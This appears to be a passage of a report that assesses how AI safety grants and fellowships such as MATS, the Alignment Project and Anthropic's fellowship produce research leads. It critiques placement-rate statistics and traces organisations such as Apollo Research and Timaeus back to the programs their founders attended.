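- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) planned to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. This is large enough to start a team, but the subject is policy.

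### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine, makes many of its grants to individuals, often to cover a few months of living costs while they study or do research. These grants seldom include a salary for a second person, so recipients are much more likely to become independent researchers than research leads. The grants can still be important early in a career, because someone with no host institution cannot apply to a program like the Alignment Project.

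Donors on Manifund can fund individuals or small organizations. The site's project pages are more informative than most grant lists because applicants publish their budget, team, earlier funding and the ways they might fail. Geodesic, for example, warned that its early results might not hold for larger models and that AI companies might not adopt its methods. Raising money on Manifund does not guarantee that a group will last. Coordinal, the incubated company that closed in 2026, also raised money there.

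Geodesic's founders budgeted about $330,000 for three researchers for six months, or around $220,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, a $50,000 grant would pay for one researcher for less than three months. Doctoral students cost much less, so a grant that is too small for a nonprofit to add a researcher can still let a professor add a doctoral student.

### Who won the Alignment Project's grants

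Announcements by AISI and several of its partners and winners describe eleven Alignment Project awards in enough detail to sort. AISI describes three, which it chose to show the program's range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that Canada supports through CIFAR, a research organization. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) describes one in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, describes another.

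The sorting rule uses the positions winners held when the awards became public in February 2026. An award counts as going to an existing organization if the organization is the named recipient. It counts as going to a first-time group leader if at least one project lead had started running a group within the previous twelve months and there is no sign of an earlier one. It counts as going to established professors if the leads were professors or held academic chairs.

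| Project leads | Position | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Named professorships at Yale and MIT | Established professors |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Established professors |
| Ben Van Roy | Professor, Stanford | Established professor |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Associate professor and two professors, Stanford | Established professors |
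| Linglong Kong | CIFAR chair, University of Alberta | Established professor |
| Bei Jiang | CIFAR chair, University of Alberta | Established professor |
| Zhijing Jin | CIFAR chair, University of Toronto | Established professor |
| Yonatan Kahn | Professor, University of Toronto | Established professor |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Assistant professor, Toulouse; associate professor, Northwestern | Established professors |
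| LawZero | Nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded | Existing organization |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Group leaders, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | First-time group leaders |

Nine of the eleven awards went to established professors, one to an existing organization, LawZero, and one to a team that included first-time group leaders. LawZero's founder, Bengio, is a long-standing professor and one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, so AISI was not backing an unknown founder.

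The count depends partly on the counting rule. An academic chair doesn't show how long someone has led a group, so one or two of the professors may be newer to leading one than they appear in the table. The ELLIS award also includes both new and established group leaders. Geiping joined the institute in 2023 and leads a large team, while Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi started their groups there in September and October 2025. Counted individually, two of the 16 named people are new group leaders.

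This sample shows that a large part of the program went to people who were already independent, but it can't show how all 60 awards divide. It probably contains too many professors, because universities like to publicize their professors' grants, while a nonprofit with three staff may not publicize its own.

#### Bringing in leads from other fields

Many of these professors were not AI safety researchers in the usual sense. Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect behavior, and will apply that work to controlling AI systems. Kahn wants to use simulated data from particle physics, where the researcher knows the true answer, to test what models learn. Silverstein and Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein helped develop, to see whether it makes the results of training easier to predict.

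The Alignment Project paid researchers who already knew how to choose questions and manage a group to work on an alignment question of their choice. This may be the quickest way to add research leads to AI safety, because these researchers don't need the years that a student takes to develop judgment. The Anthropic Residency recruits similar people but gives them a problem and a mentor, while AISI lets them write the proposal and keep their university jobs.

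The effect may be temporary. The Canadian awards provide $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. That is long enough to meet the twelve-month condition for a research lead, but a single project isn't a research agenda. A professor who publishes two papers on alignment and then returns to economics has contributed to the field without becoming a lasting lead in it. Returning is easy because they already have colleagues, students and a reputation in economics.

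### After the first grant

Renewals leave the clearest record. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended after an earlier open call. One recipient was David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $562,128 over two years for his research on language models. Ganguli was also on the 2022 list and received another grant, from a different funder, in 2026.

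Apollo Research is the better example of a new group that grew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grant table lists $277,169 for Apollo, which was then new. By the time the AI Safety Fund chose its second cohort, Apollo was established enough for a cautious funder to pick.

These examples are easy to find because the names appear on more than one list. Grantees who stopped after one award don't appear again, and professors who return to an old subject don't announce it. The public knows that Coordinal ended only because one of its founders reported that Coefficient Giving had refused its next budget. A study that relied on repeated names would therefore make first grants look more successful than they are.

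Hiring is more relevant to being a research lead, and some winners report it. The ELLIS grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. That could let Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko study much more. But both already had a post and their own group before the award became public. The institute had made them group leaders when it hired them, and AISI helped them expand.

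Published research is weaker evidence of leadership than it used to be. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September with grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, reports using AI to search the literature, suggest ideas and carry out experiments under human supervision. With that much help, a grantee can spend the money on computing and produce as much as a small team without directing any other researchers.

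#### What grant lists leave out

A grant list shows that the recipient has a budget, but it gives little information about the other criteria for a research lead. The AI Safety Fund's list names institutions and projects, but not who is in charge of the work. The Alignment Project's announcements name people, but mostly don't report how many researchers those people will direct or who thought of the research question.

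Timing is also a problem, because AISI's grant winners became public in February 2026. A winner who used the grant to hire their first researcher could hardly have led that person for a full year by December.

Funders don't usually publish the most useful records, which cover shortlisted applicants who did not win. About 40 applicants to AISI were in this group. They had passed the same first assessment as the winners and received the same help with their proposals. If AISI followed both groups for several years, it could learn whether its grants help people become research leads. Researchers have studied academic awards in a similar way.

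### Established groups or new ones

Funders have good reasons to prefer established groups. A professor with a record of finished projects is easier to assess than a graduate with a plan, and a university can hire staff and handable public money. Established groups can also start work sooner. Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce valuable work, so it did not need to create new organizations to get new people. AISI wanted mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, and most of the leading experts in those subjects have university posts.

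OpenAI's support for the Alignment Project is consistent with this preference. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organization can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are best pursued outside the leading companies. A grant to a Stanford professor serves that purpose well, but it doesn't create a new research lead. A program can therefore support a lot of research that is independent of AI companies while producing very few new leads.

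Critics such as MATS's Ryan Kidd think the field does too little to support people who start organizations. Open Philanthropy's own call contains one of the better arguments for taking more risk on them. Its staff wrote that current approaches might all be insufficient to align superintelligent systems, and that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. If so, the field needs some people who will work mainly on a new approach for a long time. A professor with one short grant and several other projects is unlikely to do that. Someone who has left a PhD to start a group has committed much more, but may find it harder to admit that the idea has failed.

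The case for new groups is strongest where no established group wants the work. Geodesic's founders argued that no other organization outside the leading AI companies was in a position to do open, large-scale research on safety in early training. They have an interest in making that claim, but a funder could check it by asking the professors best suited to the topic whether they would take it on. If one of them would, a grant to that professor will probably produce results sooner than one to a new group.

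Funders can also support new leads without relying on new organizations. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered funding for a new professor's first laboratory or a new team inside an existing nonprofit. Both let someone lead for the first time with an institution's support, and the staff are less likely to lose their employer if the agenda fails. Coefficient Giving has since become much more willing to fund founders through Project Tailwind. A first grant to one person there can reach $2 million, about one and a half times the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

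## Alumni surveys and published placement rates

Grant lists cover only people who applied for funding and received it. Most fellowship alumni never appear on one, because they take a job, start a PhD or leave the field. Program staff track alumni by surveying them or looking them up, and some then advertise a placement rate to the next round of applicants. The advertised rates are usually 75 percent or more. Funders can use them to judge whether a program supplies the field with staff, but can learn very little from them about how many alumni become research leads.

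### The 2024 MATS survey

The most detailed published survey is from early to mid-2024, when MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46 percent) replied. Of those, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or AI control and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent (56 people) doing alignment work.

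The category "working or interning" would include both a head of research and a summer intern. By their own descriptions, one respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, another was on an AI Safety Camp project, and a third was co-founding a safety company with a product. A fourth planned to spend nearly all their time on research, mentoring and building a team at their own organization, which sounds like the work of a research lead. MATS did not publish how many respondents were in that position.

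Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, a discussion site with no peer review.

MATS also reported that for 78 percent of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This presumably means about 38 of the roughly 49 respondents who had published anything, since 78 percent of everyone who replied would be 56 people. The claim is also weak because "possibly" commits a respondent to almost nothing. A fellow who wrote up a mentor's project could hardly have written that paper elsewhere, but might have written a different one. Far fewer people reported the more specific effects MATS asked about. Ten percent said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14 percent said one to six months, and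 8 percent said it had made the work much better.

The answers about jobs suggest that MATS gave people both training and a credential. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. When asked how MATS had contributed, 49 percent mentioned research or technical skills, 38 percent mentioned credentials that an employer could recognize, and 8 percent said it had made no difference. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through the program. That may matter more than the placement rate for producing research leads, since founders need colleagues they already trust.

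Founding an organization came up only in an optional question about other important results, which MATS told alumni it did not expect most people to answer. Sixteen alumni answered, and several mentioned starting research organizations to pursue a specific agenda, but MATS did not report how many.

### What the missing answers allow

If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 did not reply. Based on the survey alone, the true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of the 85 was doing it, to 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them were. The range is 54 percentage points wide because 54 percent of the alumni did not reply. For alumni doing independent research, the same calculation gives a range from 13 to 68 percent.

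Neither extreme is likely. Alumni with good news have more reason to answer a survey from a program that helped them, and those who have returned to ordinary software work may think the questions no longer apply. If the 85 who did not reply were half as likely to do alignment work as the respondents, the overall share would be about 57 percent. This figure is only illustrative, but it is probably closer to the truth than 90 percent.

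A correction by MATS is weak evidence of such a bias. Three eligible alumni had reported working on AI capabilities, or making systems more powerful. Two of them first completed the survey in September 2024, too late for the published statistics, which therefore showed 1.4 percent in capabilities work. Survey researchers sometimes use people who reply late as a rough guide to those who never reply. Two people are too few to establish much, especially since MATS noted that several other alumni had also replied late.

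Looking up where alumni work is better than surveying them because it removes most of the uncertainty caused by non-response, though someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work. MATS told a commenter that it was doing this because the survey data was incomplete and the information was usually public.

### Fellows who stayed for an extension

The fellows most likely to become leads are those who stay on after the main program, when they see less of their mentors and have more say over their work. MATS followed up with 36 fellows who took a four-month extension in spring 2024. Of the 18 who gave information about five months after it ended, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, 4 were doing some related work, and 3 had no job. One had co-founded an organization.

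Because data are missing for half the group, the share working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent. One founder out of 18 is low for such a promising group, although five months is too soon to judge.

The follow-up better shows what "independent" means in these surveys. Six of the 18 were doing independent research. Yet when 16 fellows described their plans at the end of the extension, almost all named an existing safety organization as their first or second choice. MATS found that several people were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent position. Some of the 29 percent who worked independently in the larger survey were probably doing the same, so a high rate of independent research can be a sign that a program's alumni are struggling to find jobs.

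### MATS's later figures

In autumn 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. By December 2026, the figure on its site was 75 percent for those who had graduated before 2026. Both groups had been out of the program for at least several months, so the drop does not simply reflect less time to find work. Larger cohorts may be harder to place, older alumni may have left the field, or MATS may have changed how it counts. MATS publishes the rate without explaining its method or giving a response rate, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

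The number of people is still substantial. MATS put its total at 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026. If the number of pre-2026 alumni is close to that, 75 percent would be about 335 people.

MATS also surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It had trained more than 450 people by then, so at most 27 percent answered. Because the rest could have answered either way, the true share of alumni giving any particular answer could lie anywhere in a range at least 73 points wide. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, so the results are an upper bound on the program's impact. The employment figures are unusable because the table and the written summary disagree. The answers about how MATS had helped are more believable. Thirty-two people mentioned skills, 30 a stronger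 résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Judging by the résumé and reference answers, certification accounts for much of what alumni think they gained.

#### The claim that a tenth founded something

The claim that about a tenth of MATS alumni become founders has been worded in several ways. In autumn 2025, it was that 10 percent of pre-2025 graduates had "co-founded active AI safety/security start-ups". The call for summer 2026 left out both the cutoff date and the word "active". In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd wrote even more loosely that about 10 percent had "founded something". The headline figures on MATS's site in December 2026 don't include founders.

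The first version is the most precise, but MATS didn't say how many graduates it was based on. The number must be between the 157 alumni of the first four programs and the roughly 450 people trained by autumn 2025, so a tenth would be 16 to 45 people. The number of organizations would be smaller, because alumni who start one together are each counted. The examples include research groups such as Timaeus and companies such as Workshop Labs, whose founders don't necessarily direct research.

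Kidd claimed little credit for them. Kidd had done little to encourage founders beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting interested people to get in touch, and expected that most had already wanted to found something. If so, the tenth is largely a selection effect. MATS may still have helped by introducing co-founders to each other and to funders.

MATS also lists a dozen research agendas that its fellows "have helped develop". This comes closer to describing a lead's work, but "helped" covers very different contributions. One agenda is conditioning predictive models, an approach to safely using models that predict text. The fellow Johannes Treutlein co-authored the main paper, but the mentor, Evan Hubinger, was the lead author. Another is developmental interpretability, the agenda of Timaeus, an organization that a former fellow now heads. Anyone counting leads would have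 to check each agenda separately.

### Anthropic, Astra and Pivotal

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40 percent had received a full-time job offer. By autumn, there had been more than 200 fellows, and Anthropic reported that over 65 percent had published work from the fellowship and over 35 percent had joined the company full-time to work on safety.

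The figures use different measures, so they do not establish a decline. A paper can exist for months before publication, and some fellows turn down offers. A fellow who declined a job at Anthropic to start a research group would lower the second hiring figure, though a program for research leads should count that person as a success.

One advantage of the hiring rate over a survey is that Anthropic knows whom it employs. If nearly all of the 200 fellows had finished their fellowships, it had hired about 70 of them. But the rate also depends on how many people Anthropic wanted to hire. Even if the fellowship stayed the same, doubling the safety staff could raise the rate, and a hiring freeze would lower it.

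Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* advertises that over 80 percent of the program's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. The figure covers only that cohort, and Constellation doesn't give its size. Named employers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the evaluation group METR, and the American and British government AI institutes. Astra evidently helps people get good jobs at established organizations, and some of them may have since become leads there.

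In early 2026, Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, advertised that 70 percent of the fellows in its most recent cohort who applied for an extension received funding to continue their projects for up to six months. This figure leaves out fellows who didn't apply, so it can't be compared with Astra's or MATS's rate.

### Why none of these is a count of leads

Each published rate covers at most one of the four conditions for counting as a research lead. All of the rates include people who are not leads, and most can also omit some leads.

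| Measure | Included, but not a lead | A lead who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety | An intern who runs a mentor's experiments | A physics professor who directs one alignment project |
| Has published | A fellow who carried out a mentor's idea | The head of a team whose results stay inside a company |
| Received an extension | A fellow finishing the mentor's project | A fellow who left to start a group |
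| Joined the company that ran the program | An engineer working through an existing backlog | A fellow who turned the job down to start a group |
| Co-founded a start-up | A founder who sells software and employs no researchers | Someone who leads research at an organization that others founded |

These errors in placement rates don't cancel out, so a program with a higher rate can produce fewer research leads. Suppose one program places 40 of its 50 fellows in jobs, none as leads, and another places 15 of 50, four of whom go on to run research groups. The first has a placement rate of 80 percent and the second 30 percent, but a funder who wanted leads should prefer the second. Program staff who expect funders to compare placement rates have a reason to admit people whom employers already want, and less reason to admit someone with an unusual agenda.

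Surveys could solve much of the problem by asking alumni how many researchers they direct, who chose the question they work on, whether they control a budget or decide on hiring, and when each of these began. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would show how many respondents meet the definition.

Alumni surveys would still not cover the people the program turned away. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. A group chosen that carefully would have a high placement rate after almost any program, or without one. MATS scored many of the applicants it rejected, so it could also look up what the strongest of them went on to do.

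### Whether a job at an AI company is a success

Anthropic presents its hiring rate as a reason to apply, but some people in the field would call it a drawback. This disagreement also affects how to read other programs' rates. In the discussion where Kidd described MATS's founders, Kidd also estimated that 22 percent of all MATS alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies. Without them, the placement rate, then 80 percent, would fall to about 58 percent. For a reader who objects only to the leading AI companies, the rate would be higher than that, because "for-profit" also includes start-ups.

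Commenters there made two objections. The first was that charitable funding for AI safety is limited, and it is unclear why donors should use it to train recruits for some of the richest companies in the world. The second was that the organizations with the most jobs mainly need people who can carry out research, so a program that measures itself by hiring will come under pressure to supply them, even if the field is shorter of people who can run things. Kidd agreed that MATS mentors increasingly look for skill in execution and regarded this as a strength. The second objection is more serious for a program that aims to produce research leads, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that the companies were doing good.

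A third worry is that safety programs can help companies build more powerful systems. One commenter, who helped MIRI recruit researchers between 2018 and 2020, said their clearest effect was on someone who had seemed uninterested in safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI improving its models' capabilities. Kidd replied that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni did capabilities work at the leading companies, but granted that joining some of the companies alumni choose today might later prove to be a mistake.

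The argument became much more public in autumn 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about the race between AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that, unlike after earlier resignations, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning.

Joe Benton, whom Anthropic had listed as a potential mentor for its fellows that January, had recently left its safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that the public needs outside organizations to check what those companies do. Many of Benton's former colleagues felt trapped, believing that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they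 might be taking part in something terrible if they continued.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to researchers at these companies. It argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio rejects the claim that each company must win the race because the others can't be trusted, arguing that none of them is prepared to safely build the systems they are racing to develop. He concedes that people inside the companies have access to far more information and resources than the public does.

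Bengio also had an interest in the outcome. His nonprofit, LawZero, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, and according to the letter, what it lacks is time and people. Leaving also wouldn't make anyone a research lead, since someone who moved from an Anthropic team to LawZero might well be exchanging one established agenda for another. If Bengio is right, the move could still reduce risk, but that isn't the benefit a program for leads is meant to provide.

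#### Can leads grow inside a company?

The case for the companies begins with Bengio's concession. A researcher at a leading company can study models that outsiders can't examine and can influence how the company trains them. Joe Carlsmith was already leading a research team at Open Philanthropy when he left at the end of October 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that describes it, which an independent researcher can criticize but can't revise.

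Companies also give staff some practice in leading. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, then joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several groups of fellows in MATS and another program. Anthropic also listed Panickssery as a potential mentor for its own fellowship. Mentoring in that fellowship lets a mid-level researcher start choosing questions and directing people early, at little risk, because the fellows' jobs don't depend on the idea working.

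Five months after the 2024 MATS extension ended, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. Sara Price, who took part in that extension, was on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its fellows by January 2026, which a survey at five months could not have shown.

But these are selected examples, and one company can use only so many leads. Anthropic describes itself in job postings as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". Such efforts can achieve things that a group of three can't, but they need many more people to carry out an agenda than to choose one. Most of the 70 or so fellows who joined Anthropic will therefore probably spend years as contributors. Some may later leave for an outside organization, as Benton did, and a company's hiring rate doesn't track what they do there.

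Programs could publish jobs at these companies separately from other placements, and count a company employee as a lead only when there is evidence that the person chose the research. Readers could then include those people or leave them out, depending on whether they agree with the companies or with Bengio, and an evaluator wouldn't have to settle whether working for the companies is right.

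## Tracing today's leads back to programs

When MATS advertises organizations that its fellows founded, it usually names Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, and sometimes Leap Labs. All four do research, and public information about their founders shows what they could already do when they joined MATS. Similar information is available about the people who developed developmental interpretability and gradient routing, two research agendas that MATS says it incubated.

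### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn was already an experienced researcher when he joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23. He was finishing a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen and working part-time for the research group Epoch. He had taken part in AI Safety Camp, and the Long-Term Future Fund had given him $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside his PhD. His 2023 CV also lists four student theses he supervised and a symposium for which he led a team of 12.

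At MATS, Hobbhahn worked with Evan Hubinger on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' goals. In May 2023, Apollo Research announced an initial team of eight and an agenda focused on detecting this kind of deception. The fellowship may therefore have influenced Apollo's research agenda as well as its founding.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public-benefit corporation, with a separate team building safety products. By May it had a San Francisco office, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described a shift from testing models for scheming to studying how scheming arises. Hobbhahn is still chief executive and clearly meets all four conditions for a research lead.

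#### Would Apollo exist without MATS?

In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn explains why he thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that people with similar agendas who also enjoy working together are hard to find. MATS let many of Apollo's future staff get to know one another and watch each other's research progress before anyone had to commit.

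Other evidence fits this account. Apollo launched within months of Hobbhahn's fellowship, and in its announcement it defended its unusually large starting team by saying that many members had worked together before. Hobbhahn also wrote, in a comment defending AI Safety Camp, that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but had mattered less to him than MATS.

But Hobbhahn could also have found a team outside MATS. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he argued that many people would quickly join a new organization if somebody else started it, and that the main difficulty was bringing them together. He recommended MATS, Lightcone and a London hub for AI safety researchers as places to do this. Without MATS, he might have started a similar organization somewhat later with different colleagues.

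His statement is fairly strong evidence that MATS caused Apollo to exist in 2023 with the team it had. It is much weaker evidence that MATS made Hobbhahn a research lead, because someone with his record would probably have been leading research within a few years anyway. MATS may have made more difference to his colleagues. Lee Sharkey, for example, became Apollo's research and strategy lead when it launched, and someone in that position might otherwise have spent longer working on someone else's agenda.

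### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

Jesse Hoogland was in the same 58-fellow MATS cohort as Hobbhahn. MATS credits Hoogland with founding Timaeus and developing its agenda, developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The agenda relies on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Resolution credits Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, with applying that theory to alignment. A program for newcomers could have introduced Hoogland to the alignment problem and to collaborators, but it could not have provided Murfet's mathematical expertise.

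Hoogland had less of a record than Hobbhahn. In the 2023 essay, Hobbhahn described Hoogland as fairly junior in traditional terms, but said he would have given the work at least $500,000 for a year if he had controlled that much money. A program can make a large difference to someone in this position, because few funders would find them without one. But in the endorsement MATS published, Hoogland only recommends the program to people considering AI safety and does not say that Timaeus depended on it.

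A possibly relevant reply to MATS's 2024 alumni survey came from an unnamed respondent who had organized two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment. Timaeus's founders helped run a Berkeley conference on the same subject in summer 2023. Asked how MATS had contributed, the respondent gave three answers: the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, MATS sped them up by less than six months, and MATS sped them up by more than six months. The answers may apply to different conferences, but the reply shows how hard it is to estimate a program's effect from such survey responses.

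Hoogland soon had people to direct at Timaeus. In a report on its first four months, Timaeus credits research assistants George Wang and Zach Furman with some of the work. Hoogland probably met the conditions for a research lead by late 2024, though Murfet may have chosen many of the questions.

In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the British AI Security Institute to form a new nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch under the name Sequent. Two weeks later, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* announced that it would be renamed Resolution because a software-verification startup was already called Sequent. Hoogland, Murfet and two other people from Timaeus are on the founding team.

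Resolution plans to have a handful of research directors who report to Irving but have substantial freedom over their subject, hiring and team culture. Hoogland will remain a research lead if he becomes one of these directors, but he could instead manage the organization. A merger can therefore reduce the number of leads while giving their research far more money and staff.

### Simplex and Leap Labs

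Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who founded Simplex, had long research careers before they turned to AI safety. Riechers has a PhD in theoretical physics, spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, and turned down a tenure-track post to work on AI. Shai has a PhD from Caltech and more than a decade of experience in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford.

Their agenda also came largely from their earlier fields. It applies computational mechanics, a framework from physics for describing the information a system needs to predict what comes next. Riechers had already led theoretical work on the framework. He and Shai used it to predict a fractal pattern in the internal activity of a small language model and then found the pattern in experiments.

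The MATS page *Paul Reichers* (a misspelling of Riechers) lists him as an alumnus who founded Simplex, but doesn't explain what the program contributed. The founders' funding request on Manifund describes a hackathon they ran with PIBBSS and Apart Research, but doesn't mention MATS. MATS may have helped them enter the field, but they could evidently choose research questions long before that.

They lacked staff. In the request, they wrote that being only two people limited their progress, and they asked for money for four researchers. By August 2025, Simplex had a grant from Astera, a research organization in California, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025). Simplex is now part of Astera, which in 2026 advertised a job at Simplex for a senior scientist who would direct junior researchers. Riechers and Shai are therefore research leads, but Astera gave them their team.

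Jessica Rumbelow's career shows a clearer benefit from the fellowship itself. Before joining MATS in 2022, she was a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, where she applied machine learning to medical images while finishing a PhD on interpretability. According to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*, she and another fellow, Matthew Watkins, then published a study of glitch tokens, which are strings of text that make a language model behave strangely. Vice News covered the study.

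Leap Labs' company history credits her years of earlier research, but says that the glitch-token work attracted wide interest and that she then secured funding to start the company with Jugal Patel. If so, MATS helped by giving her time and a collaborator to produce a result that funders noticed. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* reports a $230,000 grant, made mainly on the advice of an outside technical expert.

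Leap first set out to build a "universal interpretability engine" that would explain what any model had learned. It now has venture capital and uses interpretability to make scientific discoveries. Rumbelow is its chief executive and research director. She probably still qualifies as a research lead, although her work is less directly connected to reducing AI risk.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing is a way to train a neural network so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of it. For example, developers could confine what a model learns about dangerous viruses to one region and delete that region after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its four core contributors were MATS fellows mentored by Alex Turner.

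Alex Cloud already had a PhD in statistics and had done applied research at Riot Games and Amazon. In an update on Manifund, the team said donations through the site were critical to some of the paper's main results. By then, Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler were advising two more projects and writing an agenda based on the method. *Selective modularity* lays out that agenda, from technical improvements to whether harmful and useful abilities can be separated at all.

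This is better evidence of training than Simplex is, because the agenda grew out of a fellowship project. It is still unclear how much of the original idea came from Turner. Cloud later took part in Anthropic's fellowship and is now on the company's alignment staff. He has helped set an agenda and advised others on it, but there is no public evidence that he controls a budget or hiring, so it remains doubtful whether he counts as a research lead.

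### Alumni who became mentors

Cloud began mentoring at MATS in *Team Shard*, Turner's stream, one cohort after he was a fellow there. Hobbhahn, Riechers and Shai have also become MATS mentors. Programs can therefore quickly produce some of the supervisors they need.

Some alumni who could mentor others never founded an organization. Joseph Bloom was a fellow under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in MATS's fifth program and now heads the Model Transparency team at the British AI Security Institute. He has also mentored for LASR, another safety program. A list of alumni founders would leave him out, though he probably leads more research than some of those founders.

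Mentoring alone doesn't make someone a research lead. A mentor usually chooses the question and directs fellows for a few months, but the program pays for the fellows, who then leave. Adding alumni mentors to alumni founders would count Hobbhahn and Riechers twice, since each is both. When former fellows do much of the mentoring, newcomers may absorb the assumptions their mentors learned in the same place, which was the problem Adam Shimi hoped to avoid with Refine.

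### Leads who came through no program

Graduates of a fellowship helped found Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, but its two most senior scientists learned to lead research elsewhere. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. At DeepMind he led teams that built some of the company's first large language models, and he then became chief scientist of the British AI Security Institute. Murfet had a university career in mathematics.

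Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, also came from a university. Such careers are one reason to doubt that every capable alumnus needed a program. But they take a long time to build, so a funder can't produce another researcher with Irving's experience by 2028.

Established groups may not train many replacements either. Resolution wrote that too few experienced researchers were available for founding teams, and that its own hiring might worsen the shortage. It wants researchers of varying seniority but has no current plans to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, which it admitted could reduce opportunities for younger researchers.

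Programs are most likely to make a difference to people with few other routes into research. Apart Research describes Philip Quirke as an IT professional with no AI experience who became a research lead at the company Martian, with five papers and $90,000 in grants. If the account is accurate, Quirke is a more convincing example of a lead produced by a program than Riechers is. But Apart chose the example while raising money, and the title "Research Lead" doesn't show whether Quirke chose the agenda or had staff.

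### An estimate for MATS

MATS is large and old enough for a rough estimate of how many leads it has produced:

**attributable leads = alumni × share who became leads × share of those who would not have done so otherwise**

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 630 | 630 | 630 | Partly sourced |
| Share who became leads | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumed, with some evidence |
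| Share of leads who would not have become leads otherwise | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Leads among participants | 13 | 32 | 63 | Calculated |
| **Attributable leads** | **1** | **9** | **38** | Calculated |

MATS had counted 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026. The rest of the 630 is an estimate for later cohorts, including about 120 people who received offers for that summer. The true total may be somewhat higher.

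The high value for the share of leads comes from MATS's statement that about 10 percent of alumni had co-founded a start-up. Some of those founders don't direct research, but leads inside existing organizations, such as Bloom, could make up for them. Hobbhahn and Hoogland alone were 3 percent of their cohort, and a thorough search would probably find others, so 5 percent is a reasonable middle value. The low value of 2 percent assumes that their cohort was unusually good and that most later founders did not direct research.

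There is much less evidence on the last term. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they might have done without the program, and allowed more than one answer. Twenty-four percent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent chose independent research with one, and 21 percent chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. Many fellows would therefore have kept working on alignment, and they were probably the ones most likely to lead research later. But their plans for one winter don't show who would have become a lead by 2026.

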